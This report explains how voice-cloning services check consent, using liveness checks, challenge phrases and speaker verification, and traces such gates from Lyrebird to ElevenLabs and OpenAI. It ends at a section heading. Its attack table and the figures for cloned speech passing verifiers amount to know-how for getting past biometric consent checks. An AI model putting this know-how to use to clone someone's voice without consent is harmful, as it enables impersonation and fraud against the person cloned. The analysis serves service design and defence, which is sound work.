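# Liveness checks and identity verification as consent gates for voice and likeness cloning, and how they are circumvented

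## What a consent gate checks

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that software builds from recordings of a real person. It can speak any text a user types. Related services copy a face, or a whole person on video. People who have lost their speech use clones to talk in their own voice again, and fraudsters use them to pose as relatives in distress. A consent gate is a check that a user must pass before a service will clone somebody's voice or likeness, meant to show that the person agreed. The simplest kind is self-attestation, in which the user states, usually by ticking a box, that they have the right to make the clone, and the service does not verify the statement. Stricter gates require the person to read a sentence aloud, compare that reading with the uploaded audio, or require the person to appear on live video.

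Suppose a user finds a radio interview in which a shopkeeper they have never met describes a flood, and uploads it to a cloning service to clone the shopkeeper's voice. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, a guide from a company that sells the technology, describes a processing step that isolates one speaker from an interview, and it puts the audio needed for a usable clone at less than two minutes. Since the recording is easy to use, the shopkeeper's protection depends on the consent gate. If the service asks only for self-attestation, the user can get the clone by ticking a box.

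Many services have worked this way. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* covers six popular products and finds that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe a Turkish speech system with a fairly strict gate on its best clones, but acknowledge that the only safeguard against misuse of its "instant" clones is the user's own statement.

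### Four separate questions

A service that wants more than a promise can try to find out four things:

- Is a live person present at the microphone or camera?
- Is that person the same one who speaks in the uploaded sample?
- Who is that person?
- Does that person agree to this use of their voice?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. They are easy to confuse because vendors use words like "verification" for any of them.

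A presence check can show only that the requester was present and took part, not that the requester is the person whose voice is being cloned. For example, a user who uploads an interview with a shopkeeper can read the service's on-screen text aloud in the shopkeeper's place. ElevenLabs describes its verification step as confirming that the user is the person in the samples, but acknowledges that the step cannot guarantee this.

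A service can confirm that the consent recording and the voice sample have the same speaker without knowing who that speaker is. Speechify, a text-to-speech company, asks the developer requesting a clone for the speaker's full name, but it doesn't list a false name as a reason for refusing a recording. Its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* gives three reasons: the speaker misread the phrase, the voice differs from the sample, or the audio is unusable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* uses the term "claimed identity" for personal details, such as this name, that nobody has validated or verified. To verify the name, the service would need an identity document or something like it, but it may not need to verify it. If the owner of the voice is at the microphone and agrees, a name adds little unless the service has to enforce an age limit or hold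 someone to a contract.

A voice can also match when the speaker is a different person. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026), a paper on how researchers should report the accuracy of biometric systems, cites a 2017 newspaper report that a customer's twin got through the voice check at the bank HSBC.

Lawyers argue about the gap between knowing who someone is and having their agreement. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, the New York federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) sets out what two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, allege against the cloning company Lovo. They say that buyers on a freelance marketplace, who turned out to be from Lovo, hired them to record scripts. When Lehrman asked what the recordings were for, the buyers told him "research purposes only". They told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. Lehrman received $1,200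 and Sage $400. Lovo then sold clones of their voices to its subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The company maintained that its use was "fully permissioned". On these facts, a service could have confirmed presence, voice match and identity, because two known professionals had recorded their own voices, even though neither had agreed to be cloned.

A consent statement, a recording in which the speaker says that they agree to be cloned, would have closed most of that gap. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* gives the statement Microsoft requires for its custom voices. In it, the speaker states their name, names the company that will use the recordings, and acknowledges that it will use them to create and use a synthetic version of their voice. Anyone reading that aloud would know that they were not just helping with internal research.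 However, the statement does not mention advertisements, podcasts or resale. It records agreement to be cloned by a particular company, so even when every other check has worked, it remains partly unclear whether the speaker agreed to *this use*.

### Freshness and binding

A recorded statement is useful only if the speaker made it for the occasion (freshness) and it is in the voice the service is about to clone (binding).

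Freshness means that the speaker made the recording for this check and not earlier. Services usually ensure this by issuing a challenge phrase at the moment of the check, which the speaker must read aloud. The idea comes from computer security. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for logging in to US government services, explain that a fresh challenge exposes an old message because it lacks the right value. NIST's glossary adds that a value that never repeats is not necessarily unpredictable. This matters for speech because an attacker who can guess the phrase can prepare a recording in advance.

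Consent gates vary widely in how predictable their phrases are. Microsoft's public documentation for a speaker recognition service lists ten English phrases from which a speaker picks one, including "My voice is my passport verify me". The gate that Saygili and colleagues built draws a Turkish sentence from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes. An attacker is very unlikely to find an old recording of the target saying that sentence.

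A large stock of challenge sentences protects against the use of a library of recordings, but an impostor might still generate the requested sentence. A speech generator can read any sentence on demand, and 15 minutes is ample time. Saygili and colleagues partly address this problem. Their service blocks synthesis of any challenge sentence that is still pending, so a user cannot make an instant clone there and have it read the phrase required for the better clone. This does not prevent the user from generating the phrase with another service.

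Binding is the link between the consent recording and the clone. Without it, the user can read the challenge phrase in their own voice, truthfully agree to be cloned, and then upload the shopkeeper's interview as the sample to clone. One remedy is to compare the voice in the consent recording with the voice in the sample. Microsoft uses its consent statement this way, and Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* explains that, as a result, permission relayed by someone else does not pass.

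The alternative is to build the clone from the consent recording itself, so that there is no other sample to swap in. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open AI models, demonstrates this in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). For each session, a language model writes two new sentences, one that states consent and one that adds a variety of sounds, and the cloning software learns the voice from the speaker's reading of both. Using such a short recording lowers the clone's quality. ElevenLabs recommends about 30 minutes of audio for its professional clones, and few people will read consent sentences for that long. Hugging Face also acknowledges that another speech generator could produce the required phrase, in which case the service would build its clone from speech that was already cloned.

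A gate can have either property without the other. Microsoft's consent statement provides binding, since the company compares voices. It provides little freshness, because the wording is fixed and public and the customer may upload a recording the speaker made earlier.

### How speaker verification reaches a decision

A gate that compares the uploaded sample with the reading of the challenge phrase depends on speaker verification, software that scores how likely two recordings are to come from the same person. A neural network turns each recording into a voiceprint, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on speech from many people until it produces similar lists for recordings of the same person, whatever the words, and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people.

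The software then compares the two lists. The standard measure, which appears in the same form in *ReDimNet2+* (2026), a paper on speaker verification, and in *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting voices from cloning, is cosine similarity. For voiceprints **a** and **b** it is

$$s(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

To get the top of the fraction, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. For the bottom, treat each list as an arrow in space and multiply the lengths of the two arrows. Dividing by this makes the score depend only on the arrows' directions. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is wider than a right angle.

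In a made-up example with voiceprints of three numbers, the sample has the voiceprint (1, 2, 2) and two readings have the voiceprints (2, 2, 1) and (2, −1, 2). All three voiceprints have length 3, so the first reading scores (2 + 4 + 2) / 9, or 0.89, and the second scores (2 − 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.44. The software accepts a reading if its score reaches the threshold the operator has chosen. With a threshold of 0.5 it accepts only the first reading, and with a threshold of 0.4 it accepts both.

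Microsoft's service works this way, with a default threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company urges customers to set their own threshold using their own data. The version with a set phrase also requires speech recognition to confirm that the speaker said the right words. The Turkish gate's lower threshold of 0.45 does not make it laxer than Microsoft's, because different networks distribute their scores differently and a threshold is meaningful only for the network it was set for.

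There is no perfect setting, because one person's recordings differ among themselves. A cold, a cheap microphone or a change of mood lowers the score of a genuine reading, while some pairs of strangers happen to sound alike. Hence two error rates. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine people whom a check turns away, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors whom it lets through. For a threshold τ:

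- false rejection rate = share of same-speaker pairs that score below τ
- false acceptance rate = share of different-speaker pairs that score τ or above

Raising the threshold τ can only increase false rejections and reduce false acceptances, and lowering it does the opposite. *Enkidu* sets τ where the two rates are equal, and researchers often report this "equal error rate" as a system's main figure.

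A low equal error rate can understate how often a system rejects genuine speakers when it is set to accept very few impostors. Ahmed and Imtiaz tested two speaker verification networks on celebrity interviews, with about 310,000 same-speaker pairs and a million different-speaker pairs. The better network, ECAPA-TDNN, had an equal error rate of 0.9%, but it rejected 5.1% of same-speaker pairs when they limited false acceptances to 0.1%. An older network, x-vector, had an equal error rate of 8.4% and rejected 55% of same-speaker pairs under the same limit. A service that wants to accept few impostors therefore has to ask some genuine customers to record again, and with a weak network it has to ask most of them.

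Few error rates have been published for working consent gates, but Saygili and colleagues report a false rejection rate of 0.5% and a false acceptance rate of 0.45% with the threshold at 0.45. When someone other than the voice's owner tried the running system, their reading scored 0.20, and the gate rejected them within three seconds.

These rates come from only 13 consenting speakers, who gave 84 same-speaker pairs and 2,460 different-speaker pairs. The impostor rate corresponds to 11 of the different-speaker pairs. The rate for genuine readings, 0.5%, is less than half a pair out of 84, so it cannot be a direct count and presumably comes from a curve drawn between observed scores. Even if the gate had rejected none of the 84 same-speaker pairs, a true rejection rate of 3% would still have been quite possible. The gate may well be this accurate with ordinary speakers, but a sample of 13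 is too small to establish that.

### Ordinary impostors and clones

A larger problem is that the impostor in all these tests is another person speaking in their own voice, without trying to sound like anyone else. Standards writers call this a zero-effort impostor. Someone who wants to clone the shopkeeper has no reason to use their own unaltered voice.

In this invented example, a gate has a false rejection rate of 2% and a false acceptance rate of 1%. In one month it receives 1,000 honest applicants, 100 ordinary impostors who read the phrase in their own voices, and 100 attackers who play the phrase in a clone of the target's voice. The gate accepts 80% of the clones.

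The gate admits 980 honest applicants and rejects 20. It also admits one ordinary impostor and 80 impostors using clones. Of the 1,061 applicants admitted, 81 should have failed, or about one in thirteen. The vendor can still truthfully advertise a false acceptance rate of 1%.

Raising the threshold is of limited help, because a good clone scores high for the same reason that the real speaker does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stricter setting cuts false acceptance to 0.1%, raises false rejection to 10% and lets through 60% of clones. The gate then rejects 100 honest applicants instead of 20, and admits 60 clones instead of 80.

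Developers build clones to score well on speaker similarity, the same measure that a gate uses. At Saygili and colleagues' service, a professional clone goes into use only if its speaker similarity to real recordings beats that of the instant clone by at least 0.02. In their tests with four speakers, the instant clones averaged about 0.66 and the professional clones about 0.77. The gate's threshold is 0.45. Saygili and colleagues do not report trying clones on the gate, but if it uses the same kind of voiceprint as those tests, the average clone would clear the voice comparison comfortably. The 80% in the example is also plausible. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier tuned to a false acceptance rate of 0.01% still accepted between 43% and 83% of cloned speech, depending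 on the cloning tool.

For logins, NIST requires a biometric system to falsely accept no more than one in 10,000 zero-effort impostors, who make no attempt to imitate the user, and warns that this rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". It allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds, and it forbids voice comparison altogether. These rules do not govern consent gates, and a cloning service has less at stake in each decision than a tax office has, but the same reasoning applies. NIST also notes that biometric traits are not secrets, since people can often obtain them online. A consent gate is more exposed than a login in this respect, because the attacker always has the voice already. Anyone with enough audio to request a clone has enough to make one elsewhere and use it to read the challenge phrase.

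### The attacks

With the shopkeeper as target, the ways around a gate are fairly easy to tell apart.

In a replay attack, the user plays an existing recording of the shopkeeper to the check. The voice matches because it is the shopkeeper's, so a match alone does not prove that the shopkeeper was present. The natural defence is to require an unpredictable phrase, as Microsoft recommends. Microsoft also warns that its speaker verification is not intended to distinguish a live person from a recording or an imitation.

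In a synthesis attack, the user presents computer-generated speech or video of the shopkeeper. Generated speech can include the right phrase, so a newly chosen phrase no longer shows that a person has just spoken it. The gate therefore needs a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the microphone or camera. The check may look for traces of a loudspeaker or screen, or for reactions that a live person shows and a playback does not.

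An injection attack feeds a false audio or video stream into the software in place of the one from the real microphone or camera. The term refers only to how the material arrives, so an attacker can inject either an old recording or a generated one. The route matters because a stream that never passed through a loudspeaker and a room lacks the traces they leave. Hugging Face advises services to accept audio only from a microphone, not from uploaded files. This blocks the easiest route but doesn't establish that the microphone is real. For logins, NIST recommends checking the sensor and the device it belongs to, for example by having the sensor authenticate itself.

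Account sharing gets around a consent gate without any false evidence. Someone honestly passes the gate for their own voice, then lets another person use the account or the clone in it. A gate that works only when a voice is created does not check who uses it later. Speechify, for example, checks consent when a user creates a voice, and the later requests that make the voice speak are the same as before the company introduced the check.

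| Check | Attack it is meant to stop | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | None; it leaves a record of the user's promise | Any user willing to lie |
| Unpredictable challenge phrase | Replay attack | Synthesis attack that reads the phrase |
| Speaker verification of the reading against the sample | A different person reading the phrase in their own voice | Replay or synthesis attack in the target's voice |
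| Clone built from the consent recording | Swapping in another person's sample after the reading | Synthesis attack |
| Liveness check | Replay or synthesis attack at the microphone or camera | Injection attack |
| Check of the device and its sensor | Injection attack | Synthetic speech played aloud to a genuine microphone |
| New check each time someone uses the clone | Account sharing | An owner who passes the check on another person's behalf |

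## The first gates: consent statements and timed phrases, 2017 to 2023

The first consent gates took their main idea from telephone speaker verification, which banks use to check callers. A customer enrols by recording some speech, and on later calls the software compares the caller's voice with a voiceprint made from that recording. An impostor may have old recordings of the customer, so the system can choose a new sentence during the call and ask the caller to say it. The old recordings almost certainly don't contain that sentence, and the impostor can't say it in the customer's voice. If both assumptions hold, whoever says the sentence in the right voice is the customer, speaking live.

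In text-dependent verification, as Microsoft's *Use cases for Speaker Recognition* defines it, the speaker picks one passphrase and uses it both at enrolment and afterwards, rather than reading a new sentence each time. A recording of one call might therefore work for the next. A fixed text still has some value. Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use with Speaker Recognition* warns that software able to work with everyday speech can enrol people who are not actively taking part, and advises customers to have each speaker read a specific text, partly to make speakers more aware of the system.

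This idea works less well for a cloning service than for a bank. The bank has a reference recording that it collected from its own customer, while the cloning service usually has only the sample that the requester uploaded. A match between that sample and a new reading shows only that the requester supplied two recordings that sound like the same person. The check also assumes that an impostor cannot make the voice say new sentences, but the service sells software that does this.

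### Lyrebird and Descript: building the clone from the reading

Lyrebird, a start-up founded by doctoral students in Montreal, announced in April 2017 that it could copy anyone's voice from a minute of audio. The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice* (2017) found its sample clips fairly convincing. They included a synthetic conversation about the start-up in the voices of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. The software had first learned from many other speakers, and Alexandre de Brébisson, one of the founders, said voices have so much in common that it then needed little audio to learn a new one.

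Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American for its article *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* that the clips had a buzz and a slight robotic sheen, and lacked the breaths and lip sounds of natural speech. Baumann expected convincing real-time copies to be a few years away. The article also warned that the technology might undermine voice-based verification. So by 2017 there was already good reason to think the assumption behind the new-sentence check would hold only for a while.

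Lyrebird first responded to the risk by publicising it. Its ethics page, quoted in Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice*, argued that a public release would teach everyone that voices can be copied. That might make listeners more sceptical, but it gives the person being copied no say. The tool Lyrebird opened to the public was more restrictive. Product Hunt's *Lyrebird* (2017) dates the beta to 7 September 2017, and The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice* (2018) describes using it the following January. The reviewer had to read 30 on-screen sentences aloud, about a minute of speech, and could not upload a recording of someone else, such as a speech by Kim Jong-un (the reviewer's example). Lyrebird also offered to copy other people's voices if the customer had their permission, but the reviewer could not tell how it would check that.

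This design achieves binding by building the clone from the reading itself, so someone with a radio interview of a shopkeeper can't submit that instead. It relies on the telephone assumption, since anyone who could produce the 30 sentences in the shopkeeper's voice by other means would get the clone. The sentences also include no agreement to be cloned. A shopkeeper who read them as a favour, believing they were for something else, would have supplied all the software needed. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say they supplied recordings to Lovo under a similar misunderstanding.

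In September 2019 Lyrebird merged into Descript, whose software lets people edit a recording by editing its transcript. Descript launched Overdub, which speaks a typed correction in the user's own voice, as a closed beta. In the launch post, Descript's chief executive, Andrew Mason, credited the Lyrebird team with the safeguard, which required users to record randomly generated sentences so that nobody could build a model from existing recordings. Poynter (2019) quotes an ethics statement from the time as saying that the process "depends on real-time verbal feedback". On this description, the 2019 gate had both freshness and binding but still no statement of consent.

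Descript had added a consent statement by the time it opened Overdub to the public, in early August 2020 according to Descript (2020). A training manual, since superseded, gives the wording. The speaker declares that they own the voice on the recording and agrees that Descript may make an Overdub voice from the audio in that project. They also acknowledge that the account's owner, and anyone the owner gives access to the account, can make the clone speak. Few early statements were this explicit about who could use the voice. The speaker then read from a script for at least ten minutes, and preferably 30. Descript told users that it could not use training data that lacked the statement.

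The new version gave better evidence that the speaker had agreed, but weaker evidence that the recording was new. Podnews' *Descript adds Overdub, automated editing, and more* reports that its reviewers read a short legal disclaimer and then ten minutes of the script, *The Wizard of Oz*, and had a usable voice four hours later. A person may well have already recorded a famous children's book, unlike a set of random sentences. For an audiobook narrator who had once read it, the script would have added no protection, leaving only the consent statement. The shopkeeper would still have been safe, since no recording of them saying that statement existed.

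Putting the statement and the script in one project also doesn't ensure that one person reads both, so Descript needed to compare the voices in some way. Its *Thoughts on cloning voices of the deceased* refers to a "voice identification protocol" in the company's collection of training data.

The company later dropped the compulsory script. *Overdub* (Diao, 2025), a release note evidently older than its current date, announces that users could read a brief "Voice ID statement" and upload existing audio of themselves. This spared users 10 to 30 minutes of reading, but it also allowed the kind of recording that the 2019 design had excluded. The gate now depended on checking whether the uploaded audio and the statement had the same speaker.

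Descript has since returned to building the clone from the reading. Under its present rules the consent statement is the only training audio, and Descript suggests reading it in whatever tone the clone should have. This is practical only because cloning now needs so little audio. In 2020 a sentence or two would not have been enough to build a good voice. The same progress has made it much easier for an impostor to synthesize the consent statement, which weakens the assumption that the voice's owner read it.

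Descript's current consent rules are looser than its 2019 rules in two ways. Users can upload a recording of the statement instead of making it in the app, so the recording need not be new. And while Descript's 2019 ethics statement said that people could clone only their own voice, the current one says that customers can make only models "authorized by the voice's owner", which allows someone else to run the account. However, the rules exclude anyone who cannot record the statement, including people who have already lost their speech, for whom a clone may matter most.

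Apple chose a design close to Lyrebird's original for Personal Voice, which it added to iPhones in 2023. The user reads 150 randomised phrases to the phone and, as AARP explains, cannot import clips from podcasts or social media. The phone must have a passcode, and it builds the voice itself. An impostor would therefore need all 150 phrases in the target's voice, and the clone would stay on the impostor's own devices.

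### Microsoft and Resemble: comparing a statement with separate recordings

Microsoft's early customers were businesses that wanted a branded voice and hired an actor to supply it. AT&T, for instance, commissioned a Bugs Bunny voice for a shop in Dallas, and an approved actor recorded about 2,000 lines. Training on that scale needed between 30 minutes and three hours of clean studio speech, which the customer recorded before using Microsoft's website. Microsoft could not build such a voice from a consent statement alone, so it asked for the statement separately and compared it with the studio recordings.

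The product, Custom Neural Voice, had been in preview since September 2019, according to iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul*, and reached general release in February 2021. The earliest dated descriptions of the gate come from that release. In order, a customer went through these steps:

1. The customer applied for access. VentureBeat (2021) reported at the general release that Microsoft reviewed each proposed use and had customers agree to a code of conduct. By December 2021 the form also asked whether the customer had the actor's permission for a synthetic voice.
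2. The actor recorded the consent statement. In February 2021 Microsoft described it only in outline, as an acknowledgement that the actor understood the technology and knew the customer was having a voice made. Adeogba's *How to Create a Custom Neural Voice* (2021), from that December, gives the exact words, which Microsoft still uses in English.
3. The customer uploaded the statement and the training recordings as separate files. Microsoft made a "voice talent profile" from the statement, and the customer had to link the training recordings to that profile. This step too appears in the December 2021 instructions.
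4. Microsoft could check the words. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech*, an undated document that also covers later products, explains that the company may use speech recognition to transcribe the statement and compare it with the required script.
5. Microsoft compared the voices before training began, a step it had announced in February 2021. The software made one voiceprint from the statement and others from randomly chosen training audio, and looked for a match with "reasonable confidence". If the voices did not match, Adeogba warned, Microsoft would not process the training request.

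It is unclear how regularly Microsoft ran the last two checks. *Are you talking to me?*, Microsoft's account of the 2021 release, says the comparison happens before any customer can start training. Under the terms in *Limited Access*, Microsoft only reserves the right to make the comparison. Companies often draft terms loosely to keep their options open, so the difference may mean little. Still, a customer's contract would not have been evidence that anyone had checked a particular voice.

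Suppose a company has an hour of the shopkeeper's speech from an old training video and wants to make a synthetic voice from it. Microsoft's gate would stop it, because the company has no recording of the shopkeeper saying the statement, and a recording of an employee saying it would fail the comparison. The gate also helps prevent the most common innocent-looking abuse, in which a business hires someone to record one thing and later decides to clone their voice. The speaker has to say aloud that the company will make a synthetic version of their voice, so it is hard to get the recording without telling them.

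Because the statement's wording is fixed and public, an attacker could take as long as they liked to forge it. Microsoft reduces this risk a little by requiring the company name in the recording to match the one on the form, so a statement that an actor made for one business can't be used for another. The recording could still be years old, or come from an earlier project for the same business. The design assumes that no one can make the shopkeeper's voice say that one sentence, which was a reasonable assumption about most attackers in 2021, when good clones were scarce. The application process also stopped many attackers before they reached the statement, since a casual troll could not have got an account.

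In the Bugs Bunny case, the actor gave the consent statement, but Warner Bros., whose team worked on the voice with Microsoft, owned the character. A voice comparison can confirm that the actor took part, but not who may use the character, which the businesses had to settle by contract.

Microsoft tightened the rules in June 2022. Klie (2022), in *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities*, reported that the company would limit which customers could use the service and set stricter guidelines to "ensure the active participation of the speaker". Microsoft gave the same reason for having people read a set text in speaker recognition.

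The amount of speech required then fell sharply. Personal Voice, a Microsoft product that shares its name with Apple's, entered preview in November 2023 and needed only 60 seconds of speech. Liao's *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (2023) describes the same kind of recorded statement, now made by each user of a customer's app and not only by a hired actor. A minute of someone's speech is far easier to find than three hours of studio recordings, so preventing misuse depended more on the consent check. Microsoft limited the damage a false acceptance could cause by restricting what customers could build. Outside film and television dubbing, the voice could not read text written by users, and nobody could publish or share its output from the app. Microsoft also added a watermark to the speech, which is inaudible but detectable by software.

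Under Microsoft's earlier instructions for this product, *Add user consent to the personal voice project*, the customer could only supply a recording made beforehand. Under the current ones, the speaker can also make a fresh recording by reading the statement directly into Microsoft's website, but an attacker can avoid this harder route by uploading a recording instead. For its professional voices, Microsoft asks customers to record the statement with the same equipment, surroundings and speaking style as the training audio, which should help genuine speakers' recordings match.

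Resemble AI, a cloning company founded in 2019, used the same form of binding. In 2023 Speech Technology's *Resemble AI Fights for Responsible Use of Voice Clones* reported that users had to record a consent clip in the voice they wanted to clone. Resemble AI's *Our Commitment to Consent* (2024) says the company required permission "from the very beginning" and built Resemblyzer, an open-source speaker verification model, to check that the voices matched. The claim about the early years comes from the company itself, which made it later and repeats it in a more recent account of its history.

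Resemblyzer could show only that the consent clip and the training data matched, although a superseded ethics page from Resemble AI describes it as verifying the "identity" of the person giving consent. A good synthetic clip of the same voice would match too. Resemble partly anticipated this and built a detector for synthetic speech, in part to catch misuse of its own platform. The company has since turned entirely to detection, and its consent gate is no longer in use.

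### ElevenLabs opens cheap cloning

Until 2023 few determined users had tested the consent gates. Descript's customers mostly wanted to fix their own podcasts, and Microsoft chose its customers individually. In January 2023 ElevenLabs released a beta that let people upload a few minutes of anyone's speech, type some text and get realistic audio. The company had developed the technology for dubbing films, audiobooks and games.

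Misuse began within weeks. On Sunday 29 January, users of the message board 4chan posted clips of celebrity voices, and Vice found that they appeared to have used ElevenLabs to make Joe Rogan, Ben Shapiro and Emma Watson say racist and abusive things. Fortune (2023) described a clip in which Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*, and another in which Bill Gates's voice said that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS. Other users made the voices of Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton read the same transphobic text. The service accepted uploads, and recordings of these famous people were widely available, so the users did not have to beat a consent gate in any meaningful sense.

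On Monday 30 January, ElevenLabs acknowledged an "increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and asked the public for ideas, in a Twitter message that the AI Incident Database preserves. By Wednesday 1 February, it had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, release a tool to detect AI-generated audio, and ban accounts reported for harmful content. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) lists all three measures.

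Each of these measures makes abuse riskier for the abuser. Paying users usually leave a name and a card number, and they can lose their paid account if they are banned. A detection tool helps listeners who already doubt a clip. But none of the three establishes whether Emma Watson agreed. A subscriber willing to lie could still upload the same recordings, and if the victim were a private person like the shopkeeper, whom no journalist would recognise, the abuse might go unnoticed.

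A real consent gate arrived in the middle of the year on a different product, ElevenLabs' "professional" voice clones. The company had previously sold these only to large business clients. In March 2023 it began letting ordinary subscribers upload recordings for them, and it promised the finished voices for July. *Create a Perfect Digital Copy of Your Voice*, an undated ElevenLabs announcement that must come from about that time, explains the check. The user uploaded at least 30 minutes of speech, and ideally three hours. The website then displayed a text, which the company called a captcha, and the user had ten seconds to read it aloud. Software compared the voice in this reading with the voice in the upload. If they matched, training went ahead. If they did not, the user had four more tries, and after that had to ask the company's staff to verify the voice manually.

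This check combined Microsoft's form of binding with the freshness of the early Lyrebird design. Ten seconds is too short to search hours of the shopkeeper's interviews for the requested text, or to splice it together from words in old recordings. Tricking the shopkeeper into saying the line over the phone would also be hard. Against an attacker who had only recordings, the check was probably the strongest of the gates described so far. It was weaker as evidence of agreement, because reading a captcha aloud shows that a person took part, but not that they know what the clone is for. ElevenLabs intended professional clones only for users' own voices, so it could treat the request itself as the agreement.

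The retries are mainly a kindness to honest users, who stumble over words or have a poor microphone. They also help impostors. If a check wrongly accepts an impostor with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of getting through at least once in five tries is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

If the five tries were independent, an ordinary impostor with a 1% chance on each would have a 4.9% chance of passing at least once. A clone that passes 43% of the time, the lowest rate that Hong and colleagues found among the cloning tools they tried on a different verifier, would have a 94% chance. The true figures would be lower, because a voice that scores badly once will tend to score badly again. With a 5% false rejection rate, five independent tries would turn away about three genuine speakers in ten million, but someone whose first reading fails because of a noisy room may well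 fail all five. That person would then depend on the manual review, for which the announcement gives no criteria. ElevenLabs now lets a user who has run out of tries start again after 24 hours.

The ten-second limit assumes that an impostor can't generate the text convincingly in the target's voice in that time. Speed had not been the obstacle for years. In 2017 de Brébisson was already claiming that Lyrebird could produce thousands of sentences in a second, though the quality of its clips gave them away. By 2023 the quality had largely caught up. That year a Vice reporter got into their own bank account using a clone of their voice made on ElevenLabs. The assumption had therefore failed in the telephone systems it came from at about the time ElevenLabs was building a consent gate that relied on it. In 2024 testers got synthetic speech past read-aloud checks.

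ElevenLabs's cheaper product, instant cloning, had no such check. In a guide to its voices that also appears to date from 2023, the company required users only to confirm before each upload that they had the necessary rights and permissions, which in practice meant ticking a box. ElevenLabs justified the difference by saying that instant clones worked from a short clip and did not sound exactly like the original, while professional ones were nearly indistinguishable from it. Users also could not share an instant clone with other accounts, and misuse could lead to a permanent ban.

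The argument is partly right. A strict gate slows down honest users and shuts out those who have permission but can't bring the speaker to a microphone. But the argument is based on how closely a clone resembles its original, while the harm to a victim depends on whether the clone fools listeners. The January clips were made from a few minutes of uploaded audio, before professional cloning was open to the public, and they were good enough to cause a scandal. The phrase check therefore protected a product that the abusers had not used. Instant clones could also read any typed text aloud, so ElevenLabs was selling, to anyone who ticked a box, the very ability that its phrase check relied on impostors not having.

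## 2024: synthetic speech passes the read-aloud test, and services block famous voices

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call from a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. It dismissed Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters as "a bunch of malarkey" and told listeners to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, traces the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, the day before the calls, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew about AI. By 10:13 the acquaintance had made the audio on ElevenLabs' website and sent back two versions, for which Kramer's father paid $150. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls, using the phone number of a former state Democratic Party chair's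 family as the caller ID.

The acquaintance, a magician named Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to PolitiFact. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that ElevenLabs' introductory price for a month's subscription was $1, and a subscriber could clone a voice from about a minute of uploaded audio. So Carpenter probably used the instant product, where the consent gate was a tick box.

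ElevenLabs suspended the account that week, after the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop attributed the audio to ElevenLabs' software, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. In June 2025 a jury cleared him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Five months later he lost a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters. The Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that he was refusing to pay the $22,500 that the court awarded to three voters. These legal actions came long after the calls, and only the cloning service could have refused to make Biden's voice in the first place.

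### OpenAI's two conditions

OpenAI had been holding back its own cloning model, Voice Engine, which it developed in late 2022 and used for ChatGPT's preset voices. In late 2023 it began letting a few partners make custom voices. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), posted on 29 March, OpenAI said that the model needed only one 15-second sample and that the company would not release it widely for the time being.

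OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains why 15 seconds of audio is enough to imitate a voice. The model has already learned from paired recordings and transcripts how different kinds of speakers say a text, so it needs no retraining for a new voice. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result resembles how the person in the sample would say the text. Almost anyone who has spoken in an online video has at least that much speech online.

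In its March post, OpenAI set two conditions for any broad release of this kind of technology. Services should verify "that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice", and they should keep a "no-go voice list" to block voices "too similar to prominent figures". The first condition is hard to meet because a matching voice does not show that the speaker knew what they were doing, and OpenAI did not explain how a service could find out. OpenAI also sensibly urged banks to phase out voice authentication for account access, but cloning services that compare voices have the same weakness.

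A strict read-aloud check would exclude people who have lost the voice they want to clone, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. Doctors testing Voice Engine restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. She could not have read out a consent statement in her old voice. OpenAI's terms required its partners to get explicit and informed consent. A hospital can do this in conversation and on paper, but a website that sells clones to anyone for a dollar has to automate it.

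### Eight politicians and six tools

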